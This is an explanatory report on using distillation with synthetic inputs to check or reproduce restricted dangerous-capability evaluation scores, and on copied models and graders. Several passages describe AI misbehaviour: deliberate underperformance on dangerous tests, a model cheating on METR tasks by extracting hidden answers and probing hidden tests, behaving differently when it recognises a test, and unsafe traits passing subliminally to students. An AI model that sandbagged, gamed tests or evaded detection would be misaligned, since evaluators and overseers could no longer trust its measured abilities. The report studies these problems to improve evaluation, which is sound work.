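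A prediction may be more useful for checking a published score than for replacing a missing one. If models with similar public results scored about 70 on a restricted test and a developer reports 40 for its new model, the gap needs explaining. The developer may have filtered the training data, counted refusals as failures or made little effort at elicitation. An outside evaluator can't tell which from the prediction, but now has a specific question to ask the developer or the custodian.

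## How does distillation with synthetic inputs work?

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. AI companies mostly use it to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. It could help an outside evaluator because the student can learn from synthetic inputs, which are prompts, tasks or responses generated by a program or language model to replace real ones. Nobody seems to have published a study that distils a frontier model or its grader on synthetic inputs and compares the copy with the original on a restricted dangerous-capability test. The evidence is indirect because it comes from risk scores, text classifiers, small language models and safety filters.

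### Copying the model or copying the grader

The teacher can be the model under test, and the student is trained on its answers to synthetic questions. This copy is useful when the model and the restricted items can't be brought together. For example, a government custodian may be unable to send classified questions to a company's servers, and the company may refuse to hand over the model. The custodian could then run the restricted items on the student and publish the student's score. For an outside evaluator who can already query the model, a student seems to add little, because the evaluator still lacks the restricted items.

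The teacher can also be the restricted grader. The custodian grades a large set of synthetic responses and trains a student on the grades, and outsiders then use the student to score responses from new models. This only works if the grader's standards apply to many questions. A rubric that gives two points for mentioning cold alcohol can't be used without the strawberry question it was written for. The bacterial benchmark B3 would be a better candidate, because its experts rate every response on the same general qualities.

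| | Copy of the model | Copy of the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Who trains the student | The developer, or an outside evaluator with the developer's permission | The custodian, or a contractor with access to the grader |
| What leaves the custodian | The student's score on the restricted items | The student, or the grader's verdicts on synthetic responses |
| What the outside evaluator can do | Compare the student's restricted score with the published one | Score new responses without seeing the rubric |

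Outsiders have copied closed models before to audit them. In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) studied risk scores from policing, criminal justice and lending. They trained student models on records that already included a score, without querying the scoring models. The students were additive models, which are easy to inspect because they sum the separate effects of each feature. As a check, they copied a known formula for the risk that someone stopped by the New York police has a weapon. The formula gives three points for a suspicious object, one for the sight or sound of criminal activity and one for a bulge in clothing. A student trained on 126,457 records with 40 features recovered the weights of 3, 1 and 1 and gave the other features a weight of zero.

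Tan and colleagues also trained a second student of the same kind on what happened to each person, such as whether they reoffended. If both students tend to make large errors on the same people, the records probably lack information that the original model used. The test suggested that public data on COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk of reoffending, lacked such information. However, these teachers were much simpler than a language model, and the records were real rather than synthetic.

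### The steps

Suppose a custodian wants to copy the grader for the test on faulty laboratory protocols. A language model writes new protocols with planted errors, much as an evaluator would generate test items, and then writes several responses to each one, which should range from correct diagnoses to wrong answers and refusals. The custodian runs the real grader on every response and records the probability it assigns to a pass. If the grader is a panel of experts, this could be the share who pass the response.

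Training then adjusts the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. The usual objective is to minimize

L = (1/N) Σ KL(T(·|xᵢ), S(·|xᵢ))

where the xᵢ are the *N* synthetic inputs, T is the teacher and S is the student. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a single input is

KL(T, S) = Σ T(y|x) × ln(T(y|x) / S(y|x))

with the sum running over the possible outputs *y*. In words, the objective is the average, over all the synthetic inputs, of how badly the student's probabilities match the teacher's. It is zero only if they match exactly on every input. If the grader passes a response with probability 0.9 and the student says 0.6, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. If the student says 0.1, it is 1.76. The penalty is severe when the student considers something unlikely that the teacher considers likely.

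Swapping T and S gives a different objective. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training* that the order used here pushes the student to give some probability to everything the teacher might produce, while the reverse order lets it concentrate on the teacher's most likely outputs. The order used here seems better for a dangerous-capability evaluation, where a rare output may matter most.

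When the teacher is a language model, the divergence compares its probabilities for each next word or part of a word with the student's. An outsider often can't see those probabilities and has to train the student on the teacher's finished text. *Pedagogically-Inspired Data Synthesis for Language Model Knowledge Distillation* (2026) attributes the popularity of this approach partly to the closed parameters of models such as GPT-4. It also mentions that different models split text into words differently, which makes their probabilities hard to compare.

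After the first round of training, the custodian looks for inputs on which student and teacher disagree and adds more like them. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Prompting to Distill*, automated this search for text classifiers. They rewarded a generator with the teacher's probability for the category it rated most likely, minus the student's probability for the same category. The reward fell to nearly zero once the student had learned a type of sentence, so the generator began producing other types. When they rewarded the generator only for the teacher's confidence, one student's accuracy on film-review sentences fell from 92.1% to 88.4%, and a smaller student's fell from 87.7% to 81.1%. On news articles, an easier task, the difference was less than 0.2 points.

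Finally, the custodian runs the teacher and the student on restricted material that was not used in training and publishes how often they agree. *K2P* (2026), which describes a method for distilling a model's knowledge into prompts, warns that measuring agreement can reward shared mistakes, since correcting a student's error may move it further from a teacher that is wrong. Someone reproducing a published score does want the student to share the teacher's mistakes, but even perfect agreement would not be evidence that the teacher was right.

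### What good results on synthetic inputs prove

A custodian may be unwilling to do that last comparison. The outside evaluator then knows only how well the student matches the teacher on synthetic inputs, and needs to know what this implies for the restricted test.

Let T(x) and S(x) now stand for the teacher's and the student's scores on an input *x*, each between 0 and 1, and let d(x) = |T(x) − S(x)| be their disagreement. P is the distribution of inputs in the restricted test and Q is the distribution of synthetic inputs, so P(x) and Q(x) are the chances of drawing *x* from each. E_P and E_Q are averages over the two. The difference between the average restricted scores can't be larger than the average disagreement, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel:

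|E_P[T] − E_P[S]| ≤ E_P[d]

The average disagreement on the restricted test equals the average on synthetic inputs plus a term for the different mix of inputs:

E_P[d] = E_Q[d] + Σ (P(x) − Q(x)) × d(x)

Since d(x) is between 0 and 1, the sum is largest if d(x) is 1 wherever P(x) is greater than Q(x) and 0 everywhere else. It then equals the total amount by which P exceeds Q. This amount is the total variation distance, TV(P, Q), which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap at all. Therefore

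restricted-test error ≤ E_Q[d] + TV(P, Q)

If the average disagreement on synthetic inputs is 0.03 and the total variation distance is 0.20, the error is at most 0.23. If the student scores 50 out of 100 on the restricted test, the teacher's score could be anywhere from 27 to 73.

Errors close to the limit are possible. Suppose a fifth of the restricted items involve a technique that never appears in the synthetic inputs, and the student disagrees completely with the teacher on all of them. If its disagreement on the remaining items is 0.03, its overall disagreement is 0.8 × 0.03 + 0.2 × 1, or 0.224. Further training on the same kind of synthetic input could reduce the 0.03 to zero without changing the 0.20 from the missing technique.

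The evaluator can estimate the first term on fresh synthetic inputs. For a pass-or-fail grader, the training objective also bounds it, because the average disagreement is at most the square root of half the average divergence, by Pinsker's inequality. An average divergence of 0.0018 guarantees an average disagreement of at most 0.03.

Outsiders usually don't know P, so they can't measure the second term. In *Data-Free Distillation of Language Model by Text-to-Text Transfer*, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2023) also lacked the training data and concluded that they could not calculate the difference directly. They instead generated varied text that the teacher could classify with confidence. By contrast, *Beyond Statistical Priors* (2026) measures how well synthetic pictures cover a standard photograph collection, which is possible because the collection is public.

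A description of the restricted test is of limited help in matching the synthetic inputs to it. If the test is 40% purification, 30% growing cells and 30% measurement, and the synthetic inputs are 60%, 30% and 10%, then the total variation distance between them is at least 0.20. It could be much larger, because the items within each topic may also differ. Matching the proportions removes this minimum but doesn't limit how large the distance can be. The custodian can avoid this problem by measuring the disagreement directly on the restricted items.

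### From image classifiers to language models

Most research on distillation with synthetic inputs has dealt with missing training data rather than missing test items. Engineers wanted to compress image classifiers without the photographs used to train them, and called this data-free distillation. One approach grew out of DeepDream, a 2015 program that started with random pixels and changed them until a classifier labeled the picture as a particular object with high confidence. DeepInversion (2020) made such pictures more realistic by matching statistics stored inside the teacher, the classifier being compressed. Someone with only query access can't see those statistics. Other researchers trained a second network to generate the pictures.

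*Deep Classifier Mimicry without Data Access* (Braun, Mundt and Kersting, 2024) describes two ways these methods go wrong. The pictures a teacher is most confident about are often far from the boundary between categories, so the student learns a boundary that is too simple. A generator may also keep producing the same few kinds of picture. The paper's method instead pulls pairs of synthetic pictures from different categories towards each other and uses noise to spread them along the boundary. On a collection of photographs in ten categories, a student trained with the full method reached 71% accuracy, compared with 16% for the most basic version. For a grader, the equivalent of pictures near the boundary would be responses that only just pass or only just fail, so a custodian should generate plenty of those.

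Text was harder, and an early method produced strings of broken words. Ma and colleagues got readable sentences by having GPT-2, an early language model, continue short openings. Their larger student classified real news articles with 93.7% accuracy, almost as well as a student trained on real articles (94.1%) and much better than one trained on random words (85.4%). The teacher scored 94.8%. An outsider would probably do worse, because this student started with a copy of the teacher's first six layers.

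The paper also reports 98.9% "agreement" between the two, but this is just the student's accuracy divided by the teacher's. With these accuracies, they could disagree on 1% to 11.5% of the articles, depending on how much their errors overlap.

Bai and colleagues then extended data-free distillation to models that generate text. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Knowledge Distillation for Diffusion Language Models* that more synthetic data can make a student worse. Diffusion language models write by filling in masked words over several steps. The researchers distilled Dream, a model with 7 billion parameters, into a student with 93 million. They judged the student's text by its perplexity, which is lower, and better, when another language model assigns the text a higher probability. Perplexity fell from 46.6 with 30 million tokens (words or parts of words) of teacher text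 to 25.2 with 300 million, but rose to 44.5 with 500 million.

They explain that each word the student fills in becomes part of its input at the next step, so a student trained on the teacher's text never practises recovering from its own mistakes. They prove that a student can match the teacher perfectly in every situation seen in training and still produce almost nothing that resembles real data. For example, suppose every real sequence is either ten As or ten Bs. A student that fills all ten positions independently, choosing A or B with equal probability, has a 2 in 1,024 chance of producing a valid sequence.

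The remedy was to let the student write and have the teacher supply probabilities for the student's own partial text, which lowered the perplexity to 19.8. Perplexity doesn't measure fidelity, however. In another experiment by Sun and colleagues, a student reached a perplexity of 24.8 when its teacher's was 27.0, and a perfect copy would have matched the teacher. The main lesson for an evaluator is that a copy of a model can drift from the original over a long answer or a task with many steps, even if it did well on every training example. A grader that gives a single verdict doesn't have this problem.

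### How much of the score belongs to the student

A perfect copy would match its teacher's score on any test, but real students differ in size and prior knowledge. Liu and colleagues showed a 70-billion-parameter Llama model a few real questions at a time from ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, and had it write 100,000 more. The teacher, a fine-tuned version of the same base model, answered them. They trained three smaller Llama models on these answers and then on about 1,100 real questions. The teacher scored 91.4% on the test.

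| Student's parameters | Ordinary training on real questions | Distillation on real questions | Synthetic questions first, then real ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 26.7% | 38.1% | 70.3% |
| 3 billion | 64.3% | 68.7% | 80.5% |
| 8 billion | 78.0% | 77.1% | 85.7% |

The synthetic questions helped all three students, especially the smallest. Most of the improvement came from the first part of the synthetic data, and adding more made progressively less difference. However, the students' final scores were still 6 to 21 points below the teacher's, and an evaluator who used them to estimate an unknown score would get three quite different answers. The largest student had reached 78% without any distillation, so its final score reflects its own training at least as much as the teacher's ability.

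Another experiment in the study shows this confounding more clearly. An 8-billion-parameter student averaged 51.5% on five general benchmarks after distillation from a teacher that averaged 66.4%. The same student averaged 51.6% when the researchers trained it on the same data without a teacher, so its score showed almost nothing about the teacher. The teacher had been trained on the same dataset, so the student probably had little more to learn from it. A stronger teacher with different training raised the student's average by about four points.

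The copy also fell further behind the teacher on some tests than on others. It scored 10 points lower on InFoBench, which tests following detailed instructions, and 22 points lower on MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge and reasoning. Adding a fixed correction to every score would therefore not have recovered the teacher's scores.

A custodian can check for confounding by testing the student on the restricted items before and after distillation. It would also help to distil a second, initially identical student from a different teacher and test it too. If all the scores are similar, they are little evidence about the model under test. A low score could also mean that the student was too small to learn what the teacher knows, so it is reassuring only if the same kind of student has matched other strong teachers on comparable items.

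Capacity can also limit a copied grader. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) tested language models as judges working from text alone, and most of them missed nearly everything that a grader with specialized biology software flagged. More training examples would probably not close that gap, because the copied grader would also need the software.

### A distilled safety classifier

The closest recent parallel to copying a grader is *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026), which describes how to make a safety filter small enough for an ordinary computer. The researchers had Llama Guard 3 8B, an open model that detects unsafe prompts, label about 97,000 prompts as safe or as belonging to one of seven categories of harm. They then trained six much smaller models on those labels. The prompts came from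 public datasets, so the inputs weren't purely synthetic. For the final test, they used 6,361 other prompts that they had labelled without Llama Guard.

The teacher was not very accurate. They chose it because it had the best macro-F1 of the candidates, but that was only 0.517, and a perfect classifier would score 1. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all seven categories. A category's F1 combines the share of prompts flagged for the category that actually belong to it with the share of the category's prompts that the model flags. On the main part of the final test, the teacher scored 0.556 and the best student scored 0.529.

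That student was a simple program based on short sequences of words and letters. It also raised false alarms on 25% of harmless prompts, compared with 5% for the teacher, so a student can come close to its teacher on one measure and still behave very differently on another.

The overall results also don't determine how often the teacher and a student gave the same verdict. DistilBERT, a student with 66 million parameters, flagged 4,442 of the 5,761 harmful prompts and 62 of the 600 harmless ones. The teacher flagged 4,241 and 29. They must have disagreed on at least 234 prompts, or 3.7% of the total, but could have disagreed on as many as 46%. A custodian who releases a copied grader should therefore publish how often it agrees with the original on individual responses, as well as the accuracy of each.

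da Cruz Filho and colleagues call the teacher "a ceiling", because its blind spots pass to every student. Harmful advice is one example. On the full test, the teacher detected only about 14% of the prompts in this category, and the students did similarly badly. They suspect that the category is poorly defined, so a bigger student might not help. An outside evaluator with a copied grader would face the same risk. If the original grader wrongly fails a certain kind of dangerous answer, the copy will probably fail it too, and the matching scores could look like independent confirmation.

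Students can also develop behaviors that the teacher rarely shows. The teacher assigned two categories to only 13 of the nearly 26,000 unsafe prompts in the main training set. A student that wrote its verdicts as text never did so in the final test, but students with a separate output for each category assigned two or three categories in 4.5% to 8.2% of their unsafe verdicts, although they had learned from the same labels.

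### Hazard and permission

An evaluator can't learn much about the teacher from a student's score on a weapons test unless the student has learned the hazardous parts of the teacher's knowledge. But that student would be a second model that could help an attacker, probably held by an organization with weaker security than the developer's.

The student model may also lack its teacher's safeguards. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, warns that distilled models can keep strong coding abilities while learning little or none of the safety training. This would distort a reproduction too, because a student could answer questions that its teacher refuses. But an outsider can't train a student on answers that the teacher's filters have blocked, so the student may lack knowledge of the subjects the evaluation is meant to test.

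Permission is another obstacle. The Frontier Model Forum counts distillation as authorized when a company does it internally or when an open model has a permissive licence. It describes unauthorized copying mainly as the work of malicious actors, often in breach of a developer's terms of use. An independent evaluator who copied a closed model without permission could break those terms without being malicious. In its brief, the Forum acknowledges that benign and malicious users use the same methods, so a developer might block the evaluator by mistake. Developers also have a commercial reason to discourage copies, but this doesn't invalidate the safety concern.

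An evaluator who distills a closed model probably can't count on keeping it secret. *Poster* (2026), a preliminary study of how to detect distillation, describes a procedure in which an auditor puts the same questions to a closed model and a suspected copy, then calculates how strong the evidence of copying is. For a safety evaluation, it would be far better to get the developer's written agreement, or to have the developer train the student and let the evaluator check how it was trained.

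A copied grader is usually less hazardous than a copied model because it scores answers but doesn't write them, though it can still reveal its criteria. The Frontier Model Forum describes attackers who ask an AI grader to explain its whole method, including how it identifies errors and weighs factors. Removing the explanations would not be enough, since an attacker could change an answer slightly and see whether the score rises.

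A harmless procedure with ten steps and five options for each, only one of which is right, has nearly 9.8 million possible combinations. If the grader reports only whether the whole procedure is correct, someone guessing may have to try millions. If it gives partial credit for each step, they can work through the options one step at a time and finish in about 40 attempts. Partial credit also makes the evaluation more informative, so a custodian would have to choose between a more informative grader and a safer one. A compromise is to keep the student model on the custodian's computers, limit the number of queries and return only the average score for a large batch of responses.

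A student could also leak information about the restricted items. *Distributional Statistics Restore Training Data Auditability in One-step Distilled Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that the outputs of distilled image generators carry a statistical trace of their teachers' training data, even though the students were never trained on those images. The finding may not apply to text graders, but if a custodian's grader was trained on restricted answers, it would be prudent to check whether someone with access to the student could identify those answers.

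A narrow score predictor would reveal less, because it takes a question and outputs only the probability that the model under test would answer correctly. The developer could train it on the model's results for synthetic questions and pass it to the custodian, who would run it on the restricted items and average the probabilities. Someone who stole the predictor might learn which subjects the model is good at, but would not get any answers or the rubric.

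The predictor would still have to estimate from the wording of an unfamiliar question whether the model can answer it correctly. Like a prediction from general test scores, its estimate would not reflect special training in a subject that the synthetic questions don't cover. A full copy of the model would probably not reflect that training either, because nothing in the copy's own training would have required knowledge of the subject.

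## What is lost when synthetic inputs miss unusual responses?

Most responses to a test question are plain attempts or refusals, which synthetic inputs can cover fairly easily. But a model might also respond in an unusual way, such as answering half the question or refusing and then helping anyway. Harmless synthetic questions may never provoke such responses, and a copied grader built from few examples of them may score them wrongly.

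### Which way the score moves

| Response | How a reproduction gets it wrong | Reproduced score, compared with the restricted one |
|---|---|---|
| Partial answer | The copied grader has learned only full answers and refusals | Too high if it passes partial answers, too low if it fails them |
| Redirected answer, on a safer topic than the question | Harmless questions give the model no reason to redirect, or the grader passes a fluent answer to the wrong question | Too high |
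| Refusal followed by help | The grader fails the response because of its opening | Too low |
| Deliberate underperformance | The model holds back on dangerous questions but not on harmless ones | Too high |
| Changed behavior when the model recognizes a test | The synthetic items look more like a test than the real ones, or less | Either |
| Correct but unexpected solution | The grader has learned only the expected solution | Too low |
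| Exploit of the scoring | The grader sees a correct final result and passes it | Too high if the custodian fails exploits |

In the strawberry example, a response that identifies the cold water as the problem but doesn't say what to use instead is partial. A response about choosing ripe strawberries is redirected, and SecureBio has seen redirected answers in its own testing. A response that suggests polyethylene glycol and salt, which also bring DNA out of solution, is correct but unexpected, and a grader trained on answers about alcohol could easily mark it wrong.

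If a model deliberately underperforms on the restricted test, its score there is misleading. Suppose it could answer 80 of 100 virology questions but gets half of those wrong on purpose because it recognizes them as dangerous, so it scores 40. It might score 78 on milder substitute questions, which looks like a bad reproduction but is much closer to what the model can do. If the model deliberately underperformed on both tests, the two scores would match and both would be far too low.

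### One behavior, three results

When a model exploits the scoring, its result can change greatly. In June, METR (2026), an independent testing group, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer, and in another it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

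| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these measurements robust. Discarding the runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably. METR doubts that the model is far ahead of its competitors, based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend.

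An outside evaluator with the same model and the same tasks could therefore get a result 24 times as high as METR's just by counting cheating as success. With synthetic tasks, the evaluator might see no cheating, because those tasks might not have the same loopholes. METR also thinks the prompts and the exact wording of a task affect how often a model cheats. A copied grader that receives only the final submission can't distinguish an honest solution from one the model found in hidden files, so it would need a record of the whole run.

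METR also observed "substantial situational awareness" in the model, including reasoning about the evaluation environment. A model that recognizes a test might become more cautious, which would lower its score, or try harder to satisfy the scorer, which would raise it. Synthetic tasks that look artificial could make either reaction more common. METR warns that if future models misbehave less visibly, they may only have learned to evade detection, and that a traditional test before release can't establish whether they have.

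### How many synthetic inputs are enough?

If a behavior occurs in a share *p* of cases, the chance that it never appears in *n* independent samples is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a behavior occurs once in 1,000 cases, the chance of missing it entirely is 37% with 1,000 samples (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) and 5% with 3,000. Even 3,000 samples would contain about three examples, which is very few for a student to learn from.

Synthetic inputs are rarely independent, so the chance of missing the behavior is higher than it would be with independent inputs. If a language model makes 3,000 prompts by rewording 300 originals ten times each, they may be worth little more than 300 independent samples, which would put the chance of missing the behavior at about 74%. If the generator can't produce the situation that triggers the behavior, adding more prompts won't help. The coverage term in the error bound for distillation describes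 this problem.

A copied grader can also look much better on synthetic responses than it is on real ones. Suppose it gives the same verdict as the original grader on 98% of ordinary responses but on only 50% of unusual ones. If 10% of the synthetic responses are unusual, the overall agreement is

0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 50% = 93%

On the restricted test, where the questions are more dangerous and models may hedge or redirect more often, perhaps 40% of responses are unusual. The agreement is then

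0.6 × 98% + 0.4 × 50% = 79%

The effect on the model's score depends on the direction of the errors. If every wrong verdict is a fail that should have been a pass, the reproduced score is 21 points too low. If there are as many wrong passes as wrong fails, the score could be exactly right even though about a fifth of the verdicts are wrong.

### How real graders handle unusual responses

An agreement rate of 50% on some unusual responses is realistic. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model to copy GPT-4's verdicts on whether a response carries out a harmful request. The copy matched human labels on 93.2% of a validation set. They also tested it and several older graders on three sets of unusual responses, measuring the share that each grader judged correctly.

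| Grader | Refusal followed by help | Unrelated harmless text | Answer to a different harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 45% | 28% | 35% |
| Llama Guard (early version) | 51% | 99% | 73% |
| GPT-4 with another team's prompt | 89% | 100% | 79% |
| HarmBench's copied grader | 96% | 98% | 93% |

Llama Guard was almost perfect on harmless text but close to chance on responses that refused and then helped. The phrase search mistook helpful responses that began with a refusal for refusals, and it flagged harmless text that contained no refusal as harmful. HarmBench's grader did well on all three sets, but its training examples, which Mazeika and colleagues generated from their own templates, may have included similar cases.

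*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) rechecked HarmBench's grader on 596 human-labelled responses. The grader caught 97.4% of the harmful responses, but 16.5% of the responses it flagged were harmless. Its overall accuracy was 90%, a little below the original figure. Gao also tested three small general-purpose language models as graders. The published error rates imply that people judged 45% of the responses harmful, while HarmBench's grader flagged 53% and the three general models flagged 36%, 8% and 3%. Gao had not tuned the general models' prompts, and larger models would probably do better. Still, changing only the grader could have moved the reported success rate from 3% to 53%.

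Indirect refusals cause a similar problem in biology. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* compared a search for refusal phrases with human labels on 200 responses from 32 models. The search missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly because the models had declined indirectly. The compliance rate was 53% by the human labels but would be about 72% by the phrase search.

### Why a student loses some of its teacher's behavior

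A copied model can lose behaviors even if it is large enough to reproduce them. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) trained a network to copy another of the same design, which sorted photographs into 100 categories. The copy could in principle have matched the original perfectly. They added up to 50,000 synthetic images to the training data. Agreement between the two networks on new photographs rose with the number of images but stayed below 80%. In a separate comparison of ways to vary the training images, where the copy learned from five networks combined, the best agreement was 86%. On handwritten digits, a much easier task, agreement exceeded 99%.

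Poor coverage was only part of the problem, because with 50,000 synthetic images the student still disagreed with its teacher on 5% of the images it had been trained on. Training a smaller student for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 raised its agreement on the training images only from 79% to 83%. Agreement came close to 100% when the student's starting weights were partly blended with the teacher's, so a close match was possible, but ordinary training didn't produce it. Adding random noise or unrelated pictures to the training data made the match worse.

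Stanton and colleagues also trained students to copy a different teacher. These students often agreed with the original teacher almost as much as its own student did. So even 86% agreement may mostly show that both networks usually get the answer right.

These were image classifiers from 2021, but newer studies also found imperfect copies. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), the student model's agreement with its teacher always fell short of 100%. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that distillation can make a language model better at a task while its agreement with its teacher stays low.

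Rare behaviors are especially easy to lose because the training objective is an average. In the earlier example, the grader passed a response with probability 0.9, the student gave it only 0.1, and the divergence was 1.76. If such a response appears once in 1,000 inputs, it adds less than 0.002 to the average. The student can reduce its average error more through tiny improvements on ordinary responses. If the response never appears, the objective doesn't penalize the student at all, and its behavior on such responses depends on its earlier training.

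### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Distillation can also transmit behaviors that appear in none of the training examples, an effect researchers call subliminal learning. In the original experiment, as described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A student trained only on the numbers sometimes came to favor cats too.

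A likely explanation is that the instruction slightly changes the teacher's probabilities for every output, including numbers. When the student learns to match these small differences, its weights shift in a direction that also brings out the trait in its other outputs. This should happen more strongly if the student and teacher began as the same model, because the same shift then has similar effects in both.

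In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) studied a trait that matters more for safety, the tendency to refuse. They weakened it in two models by altering the models' internal activations, then trained students on the altered models' answers to 1,000 harmless prompts. Control students learned from the unaltered models' answers. The table shows how often each model gave an unsafe response to 100 harmful requests.

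| Model and degree of weakening | Teacher | Student | Control student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, moderate | 45% | 5% | 2% |
| Llama 2, strongest | 97% | 33% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5, moderate | 59% | 25% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5, strongest | 92% | 60% | 6% |

This experiment shows both loss and unintended transfer. An evaluator who tested only the student of the moderately weakened Llama would have thought the teacher refused nearly everything, but the teacher complied with almost half of the requests. At the strongest setting, the student complied with a third of the requests although it had never seen a harmful request in training. Both models had 7 billion parameters, and each student came from the same family as its teacher, so the ratios may not apply to larger models or to students and teachers from different families.

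A student model trained on a teacher model's outputs doesn't always acquire the teacher's own trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that transfer is strongest among similar traits. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that students of a tiger-loving teacher favored lions when trained on few examples. They tested 16 animals, and the teacher's favorite stood out from the alternatives for 2 of them with 1,000 examples and for 14 with 40,000. A student trained on a small pilot dataset could therefore show no trait, or the wrong one, and a student trained on the full dataset could still acquire the teacher's.

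They also gave a teacher an "evil" system prompt and trained students on its off-topic output. Human annotators judged 12% of a student's responses unsafe after it trained on 10,000 examples and 38% after 40,000, compared with 3% for a control. More synthetic data covers more of the teacher's ordinary behavior, but this result suggests that it can also strengthen unintended transfer.

Transfer also varies greatly by trait and task. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found it in eight new kinds of training task, but when the task was writing summaries, a preference for whales passed to the student nearly 100% of the time and a preference for giraffes never did. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the whole effect to LoRA, a training method that saves compute by adjusting a small add-on to the model instead of all its weights. If that is right, the results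 from König and colleagues and Dong and colleagues may not carry over to full training, because both groups used LoRA or a variant. The effect also appeared in OpenAI's models in the original experiment, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service works, so that result can't show whether the effect occurs without LoRA.

Reading the training data is unlikely to reveal the hidden signal, and *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) warns that standard data audits would miss it. Copied graders may be affected too, since *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that traits can travel through a judge's scores. A safer check is to compare the student model with a matched control on behaviors unrelated to its training, as König and colleagues did.

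### Choosing more revealing inputs

Distillation includes a search for responses on which the student and teacher disagree, and this search gives unusual responses more weight. Suppose the grader that agrees with the original on 98% of ordinary responses and 50% of unusual ones scores 9,000 ordinary and 1,000 unusual responses. It disagrees with the original on 180 ordinary responses and 500 unusual ones. If the custodian adds only these disagreements to the training data, 74% of the new examples are unusual, compared with 10% if all the responses were added.

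Mazeika and colleagues used this method to train HarmBench's grader. In each of 15 rounds, they generated 10,000 to 15,000 responses, had GPT-4 and the student model grade them, and added the disagreements to a growing pool. They retrained the student from its original state on the whole pool each time, and its agreement with GPT-4 rose steadily. But the method can't find responses that both models misjudge. If both misgraded a response that refuses and then helps, for example, it would never enter the pool. The custodian also needs a separate, randomly chosen set to measure overall agreement, because the disagreements are unusually hard cases.

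The responses came from 10 to 20 chat models, which helps because models differ in how they refuse, hedge and make mistakes. Using varied source models is probably the easiest remedy, but it covers only behaviors that at least one existing model shows. A grader trained on older models' runs would have had fewer examples of cheating than GPT-5.6 Sol produced, and perhaps none of the same kind. Custodians should therefore add each new model's responses to the training data before they rely on the grader to score that model.

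### Unclassified verdicts and human review

A grader with only two verdicts has to assign unusual responses to one of them. If it can also return "unclassified", the evaluator can report a range. With 62 passes, 23 failures and 15 unclassified responses, the score is between 62 and 77. If the threshold is 75, someone has to examine the 15 unclassified responses before deciding whether the score reaches it.

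The extra verdict helps only if the rules for using it suit the test. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to label responses as compliance, refusal or ambiguous. Its rules count vague deflections and on-topic answers that omit the harmful specifics as refusals. "Ambiguous" covers cases such as a request for clarification. These rules make sense for measuring whether a model complies, but in a capability test they would group a capable model that left out the details with one that flatly refused.

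Graders may also disagree about what is unclear. In *Beyond Creed* (2026), two language models graded the same responses with a "borderline" option, and their kappa was 0.64, compared with 0.71 when they had only two verdicts to choose from. Some of the difference may come from having more categories to disagree about. The greater weakness is that a grader can be confidently wrong about a response, and nobody will check that response if people review only the unclassified ones.

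Human reviewers should therefore also check a random sample of ordinary passes and failures. In Dong and colleagues' tests of "evil" students, human judges found somewhat more unsafe responses than language models did at every stage (38% versus 34% after 40,000 examples). In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), GPT-4o agreed with a human annotator on 86% of 400 responses, although it had agreed with two other language models on 90% and 92%. Kappa does not differ clearly between these comparisons, but they are still a reason not to treat agreement among models as proof that the models are right.

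People make mistakes on unusual responses too. In an audit by Gao, two annotators disagreed on 5 of 80 responses that contained harmful content surrounded by harmless text. In two of those cases, an opening refusal had misled one of the annotators. Reviewers of answers to restricted biology questions would need both expertise and permission to see the material, and even an expert can't easily tell a deliberate wrong answer from an honest mistake. Reviewers sampling at random would also have to read about 3,000 responses for a 95% chance of seeing a behavior that occurs once in 1,000.

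### Estimating behaviors too rare to observe

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how likely a behavior is before it has appeared. They measure the probability *p* that each query produces the behavior, which can be tiny but still above zero, and convert it to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

For the most effective queries, this score tends to rise by a fixed amount each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The method fits a straight line to the ten highest scores and extends it to larger numbers of queries.

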